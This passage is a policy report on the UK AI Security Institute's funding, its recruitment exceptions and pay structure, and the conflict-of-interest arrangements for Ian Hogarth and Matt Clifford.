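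Labour won the July 2024 election, and the Spending Review in June 2025 set a firm figure of £240 million for AISI. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* describes this as part of £2 billion for the government's AI action plan. The sum is larger than the taskforce's £100 million, but it is spread over four years. DSIT's research and development plans to 2029/30 show £66 million for the institute in 2025/26 and then £60 million in each of the next four years. On those figures, the annual budget was to fall by 9% and then stay flat, with no increase for inflation.

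In October 2026 the government promised "an additional £120 million investment in the AI Security Institute" for testing new systems, research and developing technical standards (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). The money was part of a package of more than £700 million for AI safety and British technology companies in Chancellor John Healey's first Budget (Koopman, *Budget 2026*, 2026).

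The Treasury does not state what period the institute's £120 million covers, although the same release describes £10 million for studying AI's effect on jobs as "per year". If the £120 million is for a single year, it would triple the institute's planned annual budget of £60 million. If it is spread over the three financial years from April 2027 to March 2030, it would add £40 million a year, giving AISI £100 million in each of those years. Ministers announced the same amount for the whole of the Taskforce in April 2023.

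## Hiring, pay and conflicts of interest

In September 2023 Hogarth told the Communications and Digital Committee that frontier AI researchers were "some of the hardest to hire people in the world right now". He was asking them to join the public sector while private employers offered them ten times as much to stay.

He gave no salaries, but the ratio is believable. The week it introduced AISI, the government advertised jobs there at £85,000 to £135,000, according to the technology news site The Stack. Ten times that is £850,000 to £1.35 million, and The Stack cited a 2018 New York Times report that OpenAI was paying its researchers over $1 million.

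Pay was one of several obstacles to hiring. A department normally has to fill its posts by open competition, which can take too long for some candidates. The people who knew the leading AI companies best had often worked for them or invested in them, which created potential conflicts of interest.

### From one researcher to more than a hundred

DSIT had one frontier AI researcher when Hogarth arrived in June 2023. Eleven weeks later he had ten, and he told the Lords that they had 50 years of combined experience in the field. DSIT put the number at 14 in a parliamentary answer that probably dates from that autumn, since it uses the name Frontier AI Taskforce. The technical team had passed 30 by May 2024, and by June 2026 it had more than 100 people, according to AISI's job advert for a Chief Research Officer. The last figure covers all technical staff, including engineers, so it is not quite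 comparable with Hogarth's ten.

Some recruits left their jobs to join. Jade Leung took a large pay cut when she quit OpenAI in October 2023, in the Taskforce's last weeks, to become AISI's chief technology officer, according to TIME's *Jade Leung*. Others kept their jobs. The Frontier AI Taskforce announced in its progress report that Yarin Gal would be its research director while remaining an associate professor at Oxford. David Krueger, an assistant professor at Cambridge, worked with the unit as it planned its research before the summit. These arrangements let academics help without giving up permanent posts for a unit that might not last. The Taskforce ceased to exist within two months of announcing Gal's appointment.

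In a secondment, an employer lends someone to the government for a fixed period. The Taskforce also worked with outside organisations, such as the testing non-profit ARC Evals and the security company Trail of Bits, which gave it expertise without adding anyone to its payroll.

Baroness Harding thought Hogarth was hiring too narrowly. She told him it sounded as if he was building "a single-discipline task force", and that in her experience the great innovations came where disciplines met. Hogarth replied that a start-up that tried to do everything at once usually did nothing, and that he was connecting his researchers with national security experts the state already employed.

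At the same hearing, Lawrence said that a central group of specialists brings technical knowledge into an organisation quickly but struggles to spread it. Amazon, where he used to work, had instead put its machine learning specialists close to the teams whose problems they were solving. A central group was the sensible choice for a unit with seven weeks until a summit, but it was less suited to the Taskforce's other job of getting AI into public services.

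### Fair and open competition, and the exceptions

The Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 requires departments to choose civil servants "on merit on the basis of fair and open competition". The Civil Service Commission's *Recruitment Principles 2018* explains this rule in detail. Normally, the department advertises the post, assesses everyone against the same criteria and appoints the best candidate. This makes it harder for ministers and officials to give jobs to people they know.

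The Civil Service Commission, which regulates civil service recruitment independently of ministers, can allow exceptions. Its *Exceptions* lists ten kinds, including temporary appointments, secondments and appointments for highly specialist skills. Departments made 6,977 appointments by exception in 2023–24, according to Civil Service World's *Appointments row* (2024).

Who must approve an exception depends mainly on pay. Below a threshold, a department can make a temporary appointment itself, in most cases for up to two years (Civil Service Commission, 2024). At or above the threshold, the Commission must approve the appointment first. The threshold is the lowest salary in pay band 2 of the senior civil service, the band for directors. This was £98,000 from April 2024, according to the UK government's *SCS pay 2024 Practitioner Guide* (2024), and £97,000 before that.

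In the summer of 2024, DSIT could itself approve hiring an engineer for AISI on a temporary contract at £95,000, but it needed the Commission's agreement to hire one at £105,000, even if the engineer would not be doing a director's job.

In 2024 DSIT marked several of AISI's job adverts "Temporary (not fair and open)". DSIT's *UX Engineer* (2024), for example, offered £85,000 to £115,000 for designing the screens that researchers use to test AI models. The post was for 12 to 24 months, and existing civil servants could take it only on loan from their own departments. The label meant that DSIT would fill the post under an exception to fair and open competition, although the advert was public and outsiders could apply. Around the same time, DSIT said that many of its recent exceptions were for technical staff at AISI with skills "not currently available to the Civil Service".

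### Class approvals

Asking the Civil Service Commission about each well-paid recruit takes time, and AISI's candidates were used to starting a job about a week after applying. AISI took the problem to the Commission in 2024, and the Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes what followed. DSIT argued that the team had an urgent goal and needed skills that could not be found elsewhere in government.

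The Commission responded by piloting "class approvals", in which it agrees to a type of appointment before the department knows whom it will hire. It first let AISI recruit a small number of people this way, for specified kinds of role. AISI had to put candidates through several technical and behavioural interviews and report its appointments, which the Commission monitored. Once the Commission was satisfied with the pilot, it raised the number AISI could hire, and it has since extended the method to other organisations.

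The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025), which covers about six months, names 33 people and leaves out any whose names are confidential. Fifteen joined AISI on 24-month temporary appointments, in jobs ranging from software engineer to head of alignment. The other 18 were secondees, mostly lawyers sent to the competition regulator. Only AISI was using these approvals to hire temporary staff directly.

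These safeguards help, but they don't replace a competition. The interviews show that a recruit can do the job, and the list shows who got it, but neither shows whether somebody better would have applied. The Commission was also describing one of its own projects, which it regards as a success, and it gives no figures for how quickly AISI now hires.

Under the two-year limit, a researcher who spends the first few months learning how government works has little more than a year left before having to think about the next job. Any extension at these salaries needs the Commission's approval again.

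### The first recruits

AISI approached the Commission only in 2024, so none of this shows how the Taskforce hired people in 2023. DSIT does not seem to have published the terms on which it appointed Hogarth's first ten researchers, or which exceptions it used. They were hired within 11 weeks, which suggests temporary appointments and secondments, because running ten full competitions in that time would have been unusually fast for a new department.

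Under the general rules, DSIT could have approved temporary appointments below £97,000 by itself, while higher salaries needed the Commission's approval. Treasury controls added scrutiny for the best-paid posts, but these controls "do not cap remuneration packages", according to the UK government's *Senior Pay Guidance 2023* (2023), which took effect in the month Hogarth started.

The closest evidence of what Taskforce recruits earned is the salary range of £85,000 to £135,000 that AISI advertised when the government introduced it. DSIT is unlikely to have created that scale in the same week, so it may well have used a similar one for the Taskforce. But it could have negotiated the scale specially for AISI, and an academic on secondment might have stayed on a university salary.

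### How AISI pays £145,000

AISI's pay scheme is better documented. It pays its specialists a civil service base salary plus a technical allowance. An advert reproduced in IT Jobs Watch's *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness* listed a base of £68,770 and an allowance of £76,230 for the top grade, so the allowance made up more than half of the £145,000 total.

The recruit can spend the allowance like any other pay, and AISI's *Careers* page describes the split between it and base salary as "civil service terminology". But the split affects the pension, because AISI pays an employer's contribution of 28.97% on the base salary only. That comes to about £19,900 a year on a base of £68,770, compared with about £42,000 if the contribution applied to the full £145,000.

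AISI has since changed the split, as AISI's *Expression of Interest*, an advert in use in August 2026, shows.

| Top technical grade | Earlier advert | 2026 advert |
|---|---|---|
| Base salary | £68,770 | £74,605 |
| Technical allowance | £76,230 | £70,395 |
| Total salary | £145,000 | £145,000 |
| Employer's pension contribution (28.97% of base) | about £19,900 | about £21,600 |

The base salary rose by 8.5%, or £5,835, but AISI cut the allowance by the same amount. A researcher at the top of the scale therefore got a slightly better pension but no rise in total pay.

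These jobs are outside the government's standard pay framework for digital, data and technology staff. AISI says this is because they require deep technical expertise in frontier AI. An allowance lets a department pay a few specialists more without raising the base salary of everyone else in the same grade.

### Whether it is enough

AISI now offers most technical recruits between £65,000 and £145,000. In June 2026 it advertised a salary of £230,000 to £240,000 for a chief research officer, who would run the institute alongside its director. Unlike the researchers, the chief research officer would get an employer's pension contribution on the whole salary, which would be £66,631 on a salary of £230,000.

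AISI has managed to hire good people on these terms. According to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), many of its staff gave up multimillion-dollar packages, and some call their time there a government "tour of duty". AISI also offers staff things they could not get elsewhere at any salary, such as access to unreleased models from several companies and a say in what the government does about them.

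That evidence comes from people who accepted jobs, though, and nobody publishes how many turned AISI down or left for a company. The same article calls recruiting a challenge. In 2026 AISI advertised for someone to work on pay and retention, which the advert, *AISI Pay and Reward Lead*, describes as "top priorities" for AISI's director and chief technical officer. The duties include developing "non-standard reward approaches", which suggests that AISI finds its standard ones inadequate. The job's salary was £44,620, less than a third of what the best-paid researchers get.

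More money would not solve every staffing problem. GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* points to rigid promotion structures and to security clearance, which can keep experts from abroad out of classified discussions. AISI can hire technical staff of almost any nationality and sponsor their visas. But the usual checks for secret work require at least two years of recent residence in Britain, and the highest level of vetting usually requires ten. An American who joins on a two-year appointment could therefore leave before qualifying for either.

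The £145,000 salary ceiling is probably the main difficulty in hiring. AISI has kept the ceiling fixed while the companies it recruits from have grown enormously, so each year it has to rely more on people's sense of mission to make up the difference in pay.

### Hogarth's investments

Hogarth chaired the Taskforce unpaid while working as an investor, and he had put money into some of the companies whose models it would be testing. If the Taskforce had found a serious fault in one of these companies' models, or praised a company's safety work, the value of his shares could have changed.

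Donelan told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that conflicts of interest were unavoidable. She repeated a remark that everyone who truly understood frontier AI could fit into one train carriage, and said anyone in it would have some conflicts, because otherwise "they would have nothing to do with AI".

Munby, who as accounting officer had to answer for the propriety of the unit's spending, handled the matter herself. She told the committee that she first defined the Taskforce's scope, then went through every line of Hogarth's portfolio with him. He agreed to give up whatever fell within that scope.

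They fixed the price at what each holding was worth when he became chair. If a stake was worth £100,000 that June and £300,000 when he found a buyer, he would receive £100,000 and the buyer would presumably keep the rest. This prevented him from profiting from what the Taskforce did or what he learned there, including during the months the sales took.

He told the Lords there was "some definite lunacy" in taking an unpaid job and then giving up valuable shares. "I've got a mortgage, so it wasn't a trivial decision at all," he told The New York Times. One of his investments was in Anthropic, which the newspaper valued at about $4 billion at the beginning of 2023 and possibly $900 billion soon after May 2026. That is a 225-fold increase, although an early investor's stake would have been diluted as the company issued new shares.

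Munby said DSIT had built a "conflicts capability dedicated to the task force", which applied the same approach to the rest of the staff according to how much influence each person had over policy. She wanted the process to be quick as well as strict, since delays, like low salaries, could lose recruits.

### Taking the department's word for it

At the September hearing Baroness Stowell, the committee's chair, suggested that DSIT publish what it had done, partly to protect Hogarth. He said he would welcome that once the sales were complete. Stowell wrote to the department ten days later. Munby (2023) replied that she and Hogarth had signed a joint statement setting out the measures, but that it was commercially sensitive and she would not release it. She offered to meet Stowell to discuss the details, and said the normal rules on jobs after government would apply to the Taskforce's appointees.

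MPs raised the matter again in December, when Rebecca Long Bailey asked Munby whether the department would publish the outside interests of the unit's leaders. Munby replied that it would not usually publish more about them than about other civil servants and public appointees. He said it might provide details when the sales were complete, but that a running account of holdings could be "market moving" for privately held companies. When Long Bailey concluded that MPs "just have to take your word for it", Munby answered that this was "ultimately how the conflicts of interest process in Government usually works".

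Her argument about markets is a good reason to delay publication. If buyers know that an investor has to sell, they can offer less, and other investors may wonder what the investor has learned. But the argument no longer applies once the sales are over, and it was never a reason for DSIT to withhold the general terms.

DSIT eventually published *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*, which by February 2025 listed four investments within the Taskforce's scope: Anthropic, Conjecture, Lakera and Stability AI. Hogarth had sold the first three, as well as his stake in Faculty, a company outside the scope. He still held shares in Stability AI, under an arrangement that he would make no personal gain from them. He had agreed to stay out of purchasing decisions involving companies in which he had an interest, and not to pass on confidential information.

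The list includes Stability AI. Its head of public policy, Brooks, had sat beside Hogarth at the September hearing and told the Lords that the company particularly welcomed Hogarth's appointment. The welcome may still have been sincere, but the peers could have judged it better with the list available to them.

The register also covers Plural, the investment firm where Hogarth remained a general partner. He could keep working there but had to stay out of its decisions about companies directly within the institute's scope. In September, Stowell had asked about Hogarth's continuing business, but he had replied only about his existing shares.

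Long Bailey's complaint was fair when she made it, but is only partly fair now. The public can check which companies DSIT thought were a problem, but not the size of the holdings, the prices, or which investments Munby decided were not relevant, because the register mentions those investments without naming them.

### Matt Clifford and Anthropic

Similar rules were at issue in a September 2026 dispute over Matt Clifford, who had been vice-chair of the Taskforce's advisory board and still chaired ARIA. On 2 September it became public that Anthropic had appointed him to a senior role, and he intended to keep the ARIA post. Two days later Chi Onwurah, chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, called this "a clear conflict of interest", since ARIA invests public money in research that often involves AI. She asked ministers whether any conflict could be too serious to manage through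 recusal from certain decisions.

Clifford decided to resign on 6 September, saying he did not want his new role to distract from ARIA's work (Times Higher Education, *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role*, 2026). Liam Byrne then asked the government to publish its assessments and the safeguards it had agreed (Business and Trade Committee, *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA*, 2026).

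McDonald (2026), the minister responsible for ARIA, replied that officials had known of Clifford's plans since 31 July and had agreed safeguards with him in August. Clifford would stay until 6 November under stricter safeguards set out in McDonald's letter. Until then, ARIA could not agree any partnerships with Anthropic and had to report to the department every fortnight on how it was using the safeguards. McDonald said he was confident in the safeguards but had asked his officials to look at ways of strengthening the process.

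Hogarth's conflict had been easier to deal with, because he could sell his shares and keep the public post. Clifford's conflict came from a job, so as long as he held both positions, the only remedy was to exclude him from decisions that might help Anthropic. As chair of an agency that funds AI research, he could face many such decisions.
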